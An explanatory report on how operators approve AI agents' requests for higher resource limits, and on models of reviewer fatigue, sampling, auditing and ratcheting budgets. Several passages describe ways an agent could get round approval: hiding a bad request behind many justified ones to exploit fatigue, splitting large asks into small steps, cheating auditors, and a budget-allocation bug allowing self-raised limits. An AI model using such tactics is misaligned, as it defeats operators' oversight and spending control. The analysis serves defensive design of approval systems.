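# Human approval of AI agents' requests to raise resource limits

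## How an AI agent asks for a higher limit and who decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing and taking actions, such as running commands, searching the web, buying a service or starting further agents. The operator pays for tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and by which providers bill), for computing time and for whatever the agent buys. Many operators therefore set a limit, enforced by software, on the money, tokens, compute or time that an agent may use. When an agent reaches its limit with work still to do, some systems let the agent, or a person or program acting for it, ask for more. This increase request goes to an approver, which may be a person or a supervisor system (an AI model or program that decides other agents' requests).

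Requests for a higher limit are meant to ensure that a person reviews the increase before the agent uses more resources. It is unclear whether anyone still examines the requests once they arrive every day. No published experiment appears to have tested how people handle such requests from agents, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of approval. Product documentation specifies who may request an increase, what the approver sees, and how long the increase lasts.

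### Why operators set limits

The most obvious reason to cap an agent's resources is cost. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud division, lists agents without caps as a primary cost risk, because a model can keep reasoning, calling tools and adding to its memory without getting closer to an answer. Memory is expensive because the operator pays for everything in it again at each later call. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of a team's four research agents got stuck in a loop of clarification requests. The loop went unnoticed for eleven days, until the team received an invoice for $47,000. At that average rate, a $1,000 cap would have stopped the agents within the first day.

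Cognition's *For People Confused About Session Credit Limits* (2025) also gives loops as the reason for the session limit on Devin, a coding agent. When Devin reaches the limit, it sleeps until a user wakes it. The limit counts from each user message, so Devin gets the full limit again each time a user wakes it.

Limits can also prevent work from being finished, which is why anyone asks for more. Ye and Tan ran 70 programming problems twice, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Average use under the limits was far below 50,000 tokens, so most of the saving probably came from the limit on rounds and the running reminders of the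 remaining budget.

Safety is another reason. An agent with aims that its operator does not share could use extra money or compute to pursue them, and a cap limits how much it can gather even before anyone notices the problem. Vendors mostly write about cost. The closest technical treatment is Zhang (2026), on *Agent libOS*, a software layer between agents and the computer they run on. Zhang assumes that an attacker may control everything the model writes, and counts finite resource budgets among the assets to protect. That attacker is an outsider who plants instructions rather than an agent with its own aims, but a cap enforced from outside the agent works the same way in both cases.

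### What can happen at the limit

An agent that does market research for a company might have a limit of 1,000 dollars a week. As its spending rises, the budget system may warn the operator, stop the agent, or do both. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes doing both with a gateway, the server that passes an agent's calls to the model provider. With the default warning threshold of 80%, the gateway starts adding a warning to its responses at 800 dollars but still lets every call through. At 1,000 dollars, it refuses further calls until the week resets.

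Some products let the operator turn off the stop at the limit. In Creatio's *Set a usage budget or spending limit*, an administrator chooses whether reaching the limit only warns or also blocks. Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it*, a guide to a system for running teams of agents, describes a warn-only setting under which spending continues past 100% and the software just logs an incident. Such a budget is an alert rather than a strict limit. Warp's *budget_exceeded*, by contrast, documents a hard stop in which the task fails, retrying does not help, and somebody has to raise the cap in the team's settings. GitHub ends a Copilot coding agent's run at the limit if a script started it, but if a person is working with the agent, the software prompts that person to reset the limit.

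Even with a hard stop, an agent can spend more than its limit. A provider reports the tokens a call used only after the call has finished, as Ye and Tan point out, so software can block the next call but not the one in progress. In the worked example in Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run*, an agent with a 50-dollar cap has spent 47 dollars, finishes a run that costs 6, and stops at 53. Snowflake, a data platform, checks budgets periodically, and its *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* warns that enforcement may come up to eight hours late. Redpanda's gateway lets calls through if it cannot read the budget. Part of an increase may therefore already be spent when the approver decides on it. If the research agent stops at 1,060 dollars, a raise to 1,400 leaves it 340.

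### The path of one request

Suppose the research agent spends 200 dollars a day, reaches its 1,000-dollar limit at the end of the fifth day and has two days of work left. Someone then has to tell an approver how much more money the agent needs and why.

nOps' *Requests*, the manual of a product for managing spending on AI tools, describes the fullest form for such a request. The requester is a person who holds a licence for an AI tool, not an agent. The form shows the current limit, suggests a new one that covers projected spend for the period, and has a field for the reason. For the research agent, a straight-line projection gives seven days at 200 dollars a day, or 1,400 dollars. An agent that had spent five days in a loop at the same daily rate would get the same projection, so the approver cannot use the number to distinguish the two. nOps also lists accounts that have used up their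 limits, each with a proposed new limit and a generated summary of why to change it. A reviewer can open a request from that list even if nobody has filed one.

Other products require less information in a request. In Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide*, an employee clicks a button to request more usage without naming an amount. The approver sees the current limit and the spending so far, then sets the new limit. In Copilot, the software around the agent sends the request. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* lists the request's important fields as an identifier, the cap and the credits used, and doesn't include a reason. The credits used include those used by any subagents, according to GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026). SourceCraft, another coding assistant, stops after a set number of calls to the model and offers to reset the counter.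 A reset leaves the limit in the settings unchanged but grants another full allowance, so a similar reset would give the research agent another 1,000 dollars when 400 would be enough.

Paperclip creates an override request automatically when recorded spending reaches the cap. Paperclip's *Approvals* describes a different kind of request, in which an agent proposes to "hire" a subordinate agent and states the subordinate's role, configuration and monthly budget. A person can approve the proposal, reject it or send it back for revision. According to their documentation, people and fixed software request higher caps in these products, and agents make their own case only for a new agent's budget or a single purchase.

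| Product | Who asks | What the approver sees | Who decides | How long the raise lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nOps | A person; automation can also open requests | Current and requested limit, reason, actual usage | An administrator or the group's approver | Standing, unless the reviewer makes it temporary |
| Anthropic (Claude Enterprise) | A person | Current limit and spending so far | An administrator, or a program with the right key | Standing monthly limit |
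| GitHub (Copilot, with a user present) | The agent's software | The cap and the credits used | The user | The session |
| Paperclip (budget stop) | The software, automatically | The incident, with spending and cap | An authorised human user | No expiry described |
| Paperclip (new agent) | An agent | Role, configuration, monthly budget | A human user | A monthly budget for the new agent |

The request then has to reach the right person. nOps can route it to whoever owns the group's spending. Paperclip puts it in a queue and sends no chat message, so the agent sits idle if the operator doesn't check the queue. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* has sample code for this stage, though it handles expense claims rather than limits. One example waits up to seven days for an answer. Another sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after twenty-four.

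An nOps reviewer can approve or refuse a request, grant a different amount, ask for more information, or close the request without deciding. Glean's *Spend Limit Exceeded* advises administrators to find out what consumed the budget before they raise the limit. For the research agent, this check shows whether the budget went to two days of real work or to a loop that a higher limit would extend for two more days. When an administrator denies a request in Claude Enterprise, the software hides that employee's request button for 30 days.

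Approval normally changes the limit at once. nOps writes the new limit into the AI provider's own system, except for certain subscriptions, where it records the decision without changing the limit. According to Redpanda's manual, spending already accrued in the period counts against the new limit, so a raise to 1,400 dollars gives the research agent 400 more dollars to spend.

The last step comes when the two days are over. A temporary increase lapses after a set time or task, while a standing increase stays in force until someone lowers it. For the research agent, a temporary increase costs at most 400 dollars, but a standing one permits an extra 400 every week, or 20,800 a year. Requests that people file through the nOps form are for a standing increase unless the reviewer makes it temporary. Even then, the software brings the raise back for review on a set date, by default the end of the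 month. In Claude Enterprise, approval sets a monthly limit for that employee with no end date. For busy periods in Snowflake, an administrator restores access after the stop at 100%, and a second stop cuts it off at 200%, or 2,000 dollars for the research agent.

A standing increase also changes the limit against which an approver compares the next request. Once 1,400 dollars is normal, a request for 1,600 looks like a 14% rise, though it is 60% above the original limit of 1,000. People who worry about a ratchet, in which a limit rises easily and seldom falls, have this sequence in mind.

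### Who the approver can be

In Copilot the user decides, while in nOps and Claude Enterprise an administrator does. Paperclip's agents cannot raise their own budgets; only an authorised human can. Some systems also let a program decide. Anthropic's interface lets any program with the right key approve an employee's request, and it records the key as the approver instead of a person's name. In nOps, an automated process can either open requests for review or set new limits directly.

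Full supervisor systems are more common for actions than for budgets, where they exist mainly in research designs. In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Ye and Tan describe a "negotiated" scheme in which agents request budgets and a coordinator allocates them, with caps on what each agent may claim. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that lets developers mark certain steps as human decisions. The agent may request such a step, but only the approver can decide it. The approver is a developer-supplied function that returns "approve" or "reject", so it could be a program rather than a person, even for a step marked as a human decision.

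### Budgets inside budgets

A cap on one agent does little to limit total spending if that agent can start ten others with caps of their own. Hierarchical budgets address this by taking a child agent's allowance out of its parent's. In Concordat, if the research agent has 1,000 dollars and gives a helper 300, it keeps 700. An agent with a limited budget cannot give a helper an unlimited one. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so the research agent could have raised its own budget to 1,300 dollars without approval by giving a helper minus 300. Sikaroudi corrected the error in the next release.

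Ye and Tan state the general rule as a conservation law. If a parent has a budget B and its children receive b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, then

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

They suggest holding back 10 to 15% as a reserve and returning whatever a finished agent has not used to a common pool. If the research agent keeps 100 dollars in reserve and gives three helpers 300 each, it can give one helper another 80 from the reserve without changing the company's total exposure. A helper that needs 250 more while the others are still working can get it only if the top limit rises, and that request has to go outside the hierarchy.

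In 50 trials with three agents working in sequence, Ye and Tan found that the allowances never added up to more than the parent's budget. But one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. An agent can exceed a correctly allocated allowance for the same reason that its usage can run past a hard stop.

Agent libOS instead charges each use to the agent and to every agent above it. Commercial products often apply several limits at once rather than splitting one. Lens' *Spending Controls* gives the example of 5,000 dollars a month for an organisation, 1,000 for a team and 100 for an agent, with each agent bound by all three. Twenty agents on one team could together reach the team's limit before any of them reached its own. If an approver then raised one agent's limit, that agent still couldn't spend more until the team had room in its budget.

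### Approving an action and approving an increase

Most approvals in agent products concern single actions. A permission prompt is a message asking a person to allow an agent to take one action, such as deleting a file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found this kind of approval in 15.

According to FluxaPay's *Spend Limit (per agent)*, once an agent has passed its monthly limit, the user can either approve the next payment once or raise the limit and retry. If the research agent wants to buy a data set for 400 dollars, a person who approves that payment knows the item, the seller and the price. Raising the limit by 400 dollars instead lets the agent later make purchases and model calls that nobody has yet specified, without asking, and a standing increase allows this every week. To examine an increase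 properly, the person has to judge a forecast and the agent's record, which is harder than judging one described action.

A higher limit lets an agent do more of what it is already permitted to do, but gives it no new permissions. In Zhang's design, a budget limits how much permitted work may run and never authorises the work, so an agent with no right to send payments still cannot send them after an increase.

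The approval step for single purchases and the spending cap also fail in different ways. Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* explains that the approval step depends on the agent's written instructions, because the software does not intercept payments. A model that ignores its instructions can skip the step. The spending cap sits outside the agent and catches purchases that skipped approval, but only after the money is spent. Paperclip advises using both.

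A permission prompt most resembles a request for a higher limit when it offers an "always allow" button, because one click then approves future actions as well as the present one. Wang and colleagues argue that such clicks keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. Their survey concerns security permissions and did not measure spending limits, so it does not show how often approvers misjudge budgets.

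### Approval rate and catch rate

The common fear about routine requests is that people will rubber-stamp them, or approve them without examining them. Rubber-stamping may come from approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles more requests, or from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice without enough checking. Automation bias can easily occur when the request form includes a suggested figure and a generated reason.

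People often cite a high approval rate, the share of all requests that are granted, as a sign of rubber-stamping. The number that matters more is the catch rate: the share of harmful or unjustified requests that are refused. Let p be the share of requests that are unjustified, c the catch rate, and f the share of sound requests that the approver wrongly refuses. The approval rate is then

A = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f.

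Suppose that 50 of 1,000 increase requests are unjustified. A careful approver refuses 45 of the unjustified requests and grants everything else, which approves 95.5% of all requests and catches 90% of the unjustified ones. A careless approver who refuses 45 requests at random has the same approval rate, but on average only two or three of the refused requests are unjustified, so this approver catches 4.5% of the unjustified ones. If most requests are sound, any competent approver will grant most of them.

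Ordinary records don't show which requests were unjustified, so they aren't enough to measure how many of these reviewers catch. Testers can measure this by planting bad requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test of permission prompts that did this, in which people caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and an automated reviewer caught 89%. An inflated budget is less obvious than a dangerous command, so neither figure transfers directly to requests for higher limits.

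Even an approval rate computed from a product's own logs can be misleading. Claude Enterprise marks a request as approved when an administrator grants it, but also when an administrator raises the limit for a whole class of employees or when Anthropic's support staff raise a limit for the organisation. The rate would therefore count some requests as approved even though no approver had opened them.

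## Models of a reviewer with limited attention

Someone who approves requests to raise resource limits without reading them may be tired or careless, or may have correctly judged that reading them isn't worth the effort. The remedy depends on the reason, since rest helps a tired approver but not one who has good reason to skip the reading. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both kinds of reviewer, but mostly for other kinds of decisions.

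### When a request is worth reading

Suppose that an approver grants every request they don't read. Let p be the share of requests that are bad, d the chance that reading a bad request exposes it, L the loss from granting one, and c the cost of reading a request (in the approval-rate formula, c stood for the catch rate). Reading is worthwhile only if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose 1% of requests are bad (p = 0.01), an approver who reads a bad request catches it 80% of the time (d = 0.8), and granting a bad request loses the company $500 (L = 500). Reading a request then prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $500 = $4. If reading takes five minutes and the approver's time costs $60 an hour, each reading costs $5. The company loses $1 on average for every request the approver reads, so it does better if the approver grants every request without reading it, even though this catches no bad requests.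 If L is $5,000, reading prevents an expected loss of $40 for the same $5. The company breaks even when L is $625.

The approver could also refuse every request unread. In this example, granting every request unread costs an average of 5 dollars per request (1% of 500). Refusing every request costs the company the value of the work behind the 99% that are sound. Granting is cheaper unless a sound request is worth less than about 5 dollars.

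*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) applies this reasoning to computer security and argues that users are right to ignore much of the security advice they get. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that prevents it saves time overall only if following it takes each user less than about one second a day. Herley also points out that banks cover most fraud losses, so careful users put in effort to save someone else's money. Approvers are often in the same position, because reviewing requests takes their own time while the company pays for the waste. They may therefore skip reading even a $5,000 request that the company would want them to read.

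People follow this kind of rule only roughly. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to five dollars of real money. The workers knew the chance that a "hack" would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much protection login codes sent by text message would give, and they chose whether to use the codes. Slightly more than half of the choices were optimal once the researchers put a dollar value on the time the codes took, and people chose better when the risk was higher. Participants also tended to repeat their first choice in a second game with different conditions. Approvers of increase requests rarely know the odds, so they probably follow the rule less closely. If they also stick to early habits, an approver who starts by granting small increases with little scrutiny may do the same with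 larger ones.

The rule also implies that people will read more if reading takes less effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies that fit this prediction, in which people checking AI output engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

### Why better requests can lower the catch rate

An approver can also read a request quickly or slowly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who chooses how many minutes to spend checking AI-written work. The chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. A defect takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and costs K minutes later if the reviewer misses it. To minimise total time, the reviewer should check nothing when the defect rate q is below

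q† = κ / (K − R),

and otherwise check for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and K is 600, which puts the threshold q† at about 0.85%.

Above that threshold, missed defects stay at 0.85% of all items because the reviewer checks less as quality improves. Someone approving increase requests would likewise catch a smaller share of the bad ones as they become rarer. If 5% of requests are bad, the approver spends almost nine minutes on each request and catches 83% of the bad ones. If only 1% are bad, the approver spends 50 seconds on each request and catches 15% of the bad ones. A low catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to mostly honest requests.

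It can also come from misplaced trust. If more than 8.5% of items are defective, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking and repair per item, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes overall because more defects get through. If the reviewer overestimates the rate tenfold, the organisation loses only 7 minutes. Approvers who are unsure how far to trust an agent should therefore lean towards suspicion.

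Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked company briefs, each with nine figures, against financial filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and switched near the break-even point. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The result supports the prediction about misplaced trust, but only for one AI model whose prompt stated the costs, and it doesn't show how people would behave.

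### What a queue does to reading time

The delay caused by reading a request also depends on how many others are waiting. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team that reviews AI output as it arrives. Average waiting time grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work takes up. That factor is 1 when incoming work takes up half the team's capacity and 9 when it takes up 90%. Every minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a busy reviewer should check only the riskier items, and check those less thoroughly. When agents have stopped at a limit, the delay also holds up their work.

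The reviewer in this model never gets tired. Adding a second approver or removing needless requests would make careful reading worthwhile again. But whoever adds an approval step is seldom the person whose attention it takes. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, describe how each needless prompt leaves less attention for every other prompt the same person has to review.

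### Turan's fatigue model

In Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the reviewer does get tired. Software gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C)),

where load is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, reliability is 1 at a load of 25. At a load of 50 it is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and at 65 it is 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2, where it stays.

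Dangerous actions get through if the software allows them or if the tired reviewer approves them. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. Turan simulated this trade-off for three capacities:

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
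|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, 57% of the dangerous actions get through when the reviewer checks every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer checks 64% of actions. As the share of actions reviewed increases, safety rises and then falls.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data on people, so the inverted U follows from the assumption. The data set has only 125 actions, and Turan alone decided which were dangerous. For comparison, language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer labelled the same actions, and they agreed only moderately. Turan counts 83 of the 125 as dangerous, probably a far higher share than among ordinary requests to raise limits. The percentages therefore can't predict how many bad requests an approver would miss. Experiments with people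 approving agents' actions, covered later, give a better idea of how the catch rate changes over a session.

The inverted U also depends on the order of review. In Turan's formula, an extra review does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end could not reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. Approvers of increase requests can often work this way, because the requests wait in a queue and many state an amount, but someone answering permission prompts one at a time usually can't. The formula also has no term for rest, so it predicts the same fatigue from 65 reviews in a month as from 65 in an hour.

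Turan's model also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. An agent could do the same to an approver by filing many justified requests before a bad one. This differs from splitting one large request into small ones.

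### Formal and real authority

Even a rested approver with plenty of time may have little information beyond what the requester provides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If only the requester knows whether an increase is justified, the approver has formal authority but the requester has real authority.

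In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who succeeds picks the project that earns the most, with profit B. Otherwise, the boss accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, which earns a fraction α of B on average. The boss's expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E),

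where g(E) is the cost of the boss's effort. The subordinate gets to decide in a share (1 − E) × e of cases. If an approver looks properly into one request in ten and the agent always knows what it wants, the agent in effect decides 90% of them.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, bosses investigate less when their interests are closer to the subordinate's, when they supervise more people and when a decision is urgent. Approvers face similar pressures when an agent with a good record has stopped in the middle of a job and several others are waiting. Overload also has an advantage in the model, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when the boss is less likely to overrule them. This may not carry over to AI agents, whose effort depends on training and instructions.

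Accepting proposals blindly makes sense in the model because the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. That is a poor assumption for an agent that may be stuck in a loop or pursuing aims its operator doesn't share. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which some projects would lose money and the subordinate can prove what a project would earn. An uninformed boss should then approve a project only after seeing proof that it won't lose money. For increase requests, this would mean refusing unless the request comes with records the approver can verify, such as a log of finished work, and not just a reason written by the agent.

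### Reading a sample

An approver can also read a random sample of requests to limit the work and estimate how common bad requests are. In the 500-dollar example, the approver should stop reading if fewer than 1% of readings would expose a bad request. By the statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts, the approver would have to read about 300 requests in a row without finding a bad one to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. At 5 dollars per reading, this would cost 1,500 dollars.

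Approvers who stop reading much earlier are guessing that bad requests are rare. After twenty readings without a bad request, the same rule allows a rate of bad requests as high as 14%. At that rate, reading a request would prevent an expected loss of about 70 dollars. The evidence also goes out of date when the operator changes the model or gives the agent a new kind of work.

### Requesters who respond to checks

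Sampling can also deter bad requests, if requesters care about being caught. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that may cheat and an auditor that decides whether to check it. If the auditor always checks, the system has no incentive to cheat and the checks become a waste of effort, but the incentive returns if the auditor then stops checking. At equilibrium, the auditor checks with probability Ω/D, where Ω is the gain from cheating and D is the difference between the reward for passing and the punishment for being caught. Doubling D halves the probability of checking but doesn't change how often the system cheats, which depends only on the auditor's own costs and rewards.

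The reading rule gives a similar result for increase requests. If requesters adapt, the share of bad requests moves towards the point where reading breaks even, which is 1.25% in the 500-dollar example. Agarwal and colleagues find that this kind of balance is generally not stable, so scrutiny and cheating may keep rising and falling around it.

An approver can do better by committing to a rate of checks in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who misreport their circumstances to get benefits or credit. To apply this to budgets, suppose an agent needs $400 but asks for $1,000, and faces a $2,000 penalty if caught. If the approver checks a share *a* of such requests, the inflated request is worth 1,000 − 2,000*a* dollars to the agent on average, so asking for $400 is better when *a* is above 30%. For an inflated request of $700 with a $1,400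 penalty, checking about 21% is enough. The approver can therefore deter inflated requests without reading them all, by checking larger ones more often. These rates assume that every check exposes the lie. If only 80% of checks do, the 30% threshold rises to 37.5%.

Commitment matters because once requesters behave, the approver finds nothing wrong and, under the reading rule, would stop checking. A random schedule fixed in advance avoids this. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that when an inspector with a limited number of inspections commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. In that model, the other side can see when the last inspection has happened, and nothing deters it afterwards. An approver with time for twenty checks a month should therefore keep requesters from learning when the twentieth has happened.

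It is less clear what counts as a penalty for an AI agent. In the work of Agarwal and colleagues, rewards and penalties act through training, by making some behaviours more likely. A refusal changes an agent in use only if its developer trains it on the result or the agent takes the refusal into account within the task. Stated penalties may still have some effect. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reports that strict penalties cut the rate of failed audits for a language-model agent to 17%. When a person files the request, the penalty can fall on that person, as with the hidden request button in Claude Enterprise.

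## Models of limits that rise by small steps

An approver who reads every request and decides each one sensibly can still end up with a limit that nobody would have granted in one step. One cause is compounding, in which each rise becomes the baseline for the next. Working out its effect needs only arithmetic. Another cause is that a job that was never worth starting can be worth finishing once part of its cost has been spent. Economists have studied this second cause at length, mostly in banks and state-owned firms, but their models only partly apply to AI agents.

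### Compounding

Suppose the research agent's limit of 1,000 dollars a week gets a standing increase of 10% at the end of every week. After n weeks the limit is 1,000 × 1.1ⁿ dollars. It passes 2,000 after 8 weeks and reaches about 11,900 after half a year and about 142,000 after 52 weeks. Over the year the agent may spend 1.4 million dollars, compared with 52,000 under the original limit. Each request is for only 10%, but together they multiply the weekly limit by 142, which few approvers would agree to in a single request.

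The limit grows this much because the approver judges each rise as a percentage of the current limit. An approver who regards 10% as a small rise grants an extra 100 dollars in the first week and about 12,900 in the last week of the year. If the limit rose by a fixed 100 dollars a week, it would reach only 6,200 dollars after a year.

Occasional refusals slow the limit's growth less than one might expect. If the approver refuses each request with probability r, independently of the others, the expected limit after 52 weeks is 1,000 × (1 + 0.1 × (1 − r))⁵² dollars.

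| Chance of refusing each request | Expected limit after 52 weeks | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $142,000 | 142 |
| 10% | $88,000 | 88 |
| 50% | $12,600 | 12.6 |
| 90% | $1,680 | 1.7 |

Even if an approver refuses half of all requests, the limit keeps growing, because a refusal leaves it unchanged and the agent can ask again. If an agent requests a 10% increase every week for a year and each request has a 50% chance of approval, the limit is expected to grow to 12.6 times its starting value. If the agent may ask a second time in any week when the first request is refused, the chance of getting no increase that week falls to 25%, and the expected multiple rises to 43. The expected limit stays level only if someone also cuts it by 10% about as often as someone raises it.

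### Moving and fixed baselines

Many organisations would try to catch this with an automatic flag for large increases. Whether the flag works depends on its baseline. In this example, a flag for any rise of more than 25% of the current limit never fires, because the baseline rises with the limit. A flag for any limit above twice the original fires in week 8.

A flag could also compare the new limit with the limit four weeks earlier. If the limit rises by 10% a week, it is up by 33% after three weeks, so a flag set at 25% is triggered in week 3. But a requester who asks for 5.7% more each week never reaches the threshold, and the limit grows about eighteenfold in a year. A longer comparison period lowers the highest weekly increase that avoids the flag, but the limit can still keep growing.

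With a fixed baseline, once the limit has doubled for good reasons, the flag fires on every later request, and approvers will probably start to ignore it. Resetting the baseline to the current limit after each review would prevent that. At 10% a week, the flag then fires six times a year, each time after the limit has slightly more than doubled. Six decisions about a doubling are easier to take seriously than 52 decisions about 10%, but if the approver grants all six, the limit still reaches 142,000 dollars. Showing the original limit next to the current one on the form avoids this. In nOps and Claude Enterprise, the approver sees the current limit, so the baseline moves whenever an increase stays in force.

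### Requests too small to be worth reading

Small increases can also escape scrutiny because reading each request costs more than it saves. In the earlier example, reading a request cost 5 dollars and was worthwhile only if granting a bad one would lose more than 625 dollars. If the loss is one week's worth of the increase, each of the research agent's first twenty increases would lose less than 625 dollars, but together they would lose about 5,700 dollars.

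Reading all twenty requests would have cost 100 dollars, more than the expected loss of about 46 dollars it would have prevented. A single review of the whole rise would prevent the same loss for 5 dollars, if it takes the same five minutes and is as likely to expose a problem. The approver does best to approve the small requests without reading them and check the running total from time to time.

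It is also a mistake to count only one week's cost when an increase stays in place. A bad increase of 100 dollars a week costs 700 dollars over seven weeks. If nobody would notice it for that long, even the first request is worth reading.

Rules that single out large requests make small steps more attractive. If the approver examines only requests above 500 dollars, a requester who wants 4,000 can ask for 400 ten times. An agent that stops often and asks for a little each time produces the same pattern, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

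### The soft budget constraint

Limits can climb even when the approver looks at the total. Suppose a job is worth 150 dollars to the company, but only once it is finished. If the agent asked for 200 dollars at the outset, the approver would refuse. Instead it asks for 100, spends it, and needs another 100 to finish the half-done job. The first 100 is lost either way, so the approver only has to decide whether to pay 100 for something worth 150. Paying is the right choice, because it leaves the company 50 dollars worse off overall instead of 100.

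The approver in this example ignores past spending, as textbooks recommend, and that is why the total ends up above what the job is worth. People also make the mistake of funding failing projects because they can't bear to write off what they have spent. Experiments on that come later in this report.

*Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines a soft budget constraint as a situation in which an enterprise can extract more money after it has started than its funder would have considered efficient beforehand. János Kornai introduced the economic term in 1979 for firms in socialist economies, whose managers knew that the state would cover their losses.

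The best-known model of how this comes about is by Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. Good projects take one period and poor projects take two, and each needs one unit of capital per period. The entrepreneur knows which kind of project she has. The bank finds out only after it has paid the first unit. Let Π be what the bank expects to get back from a finished poor project, after deducting the cost of supervising it. Whenever

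1 < Π < 2,

the bank loses money on the project as a whole but gains by paying for the second period. The 150-dollar job fits this condition, with a unit of 100 dollars and Π = 1.5.

In the main case, an entrepreneur with a poor project benefits if she completes it, but if the bank stops her halfway, she is worse off than if she had never started. She would not apply if she expected the bank to stop her, but she can work out that it will keep funding her, so she applies. Suppose that 80% of entrepreneurs have good projects, which return 130 dollars for 100. The bank gains 30 dollars on each good project and loses 50 on each poor one, an average gain of 14 dollars per entrepreneur. If it could keep the poor projects away, the average over the same entrepreneurs would be 24 dollars.

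An AI agent may bring an approver the same decision more than twice. If a job is worth 150 dollars and the agent estimates at every stop that another 100 dollars will finish it, an approver who believes the estimate should approve every time. After five approvals, the company has spent 500 dollars. A record of past estimates would help the approver judge how reliable the next one is. If each further 100 dollars finishes the job with probability q, finishing it costs 100/q dollars on average, so continuing is worthwhile only if q is above two thirds. An approver who knows that such estimates come true half the time should therefore refuse, however close to finished the job looks. Later tests of AI systems give evidence on how often agents estimate too low.

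Soft budgets also weaken the incentive to save. Maskin summarises a model by Segal in which a monopolist turns down a free chance to cut its costs, because the government will subsidise it if it runs at a loss. A team that can count on getting its agent's limit raised likewise has little reason to make the agent cheaper to run.

### What commitment would achieve and what it costs

A funder could avoid the problem by promising never to pay a second time, if entrepreneurs believed the promise. But once the first unit is spent, both sides are better off if the funder breaks the promise, so entrepreneurs have no reason to believe it.

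Dewatripont and Maskin show that dividing the money between two banks can make the promise to refuse further funding believable. If the first bank has only one unit of capital, a second bank has to fund the second period, and it wants a share of the proceeds. The first bank then gains less from careful supervision, so it supervises less and the finished project is worth less. If the project's expected return falls from 150 dollars to 90, nobody will pay 100 to complete it, and entrepreneurs with poor projects don't apply. They also observe that a central funder's budget is soft because it always has more money available, as when a state can print it. A company that charges its agents' usage to an account with plenty of room is in a similar position. It could copy the two banks by charging increases to another department's budget, though the new approver would know less about the work.

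Software makes some promises to hold a limit easier to keep, because an operator can set a cap that the approver has no permission to change. But someone else usually can change it, and will hear about it when an important job stops. Maskin concedes that models of this kind assume that commitment fails without explaining why. A central bank known for toughness might be able to deter poor projects. An administrator who decides hundreds of requests could build a similar reputation, but a user who decides only about their own session has no one to build one with.

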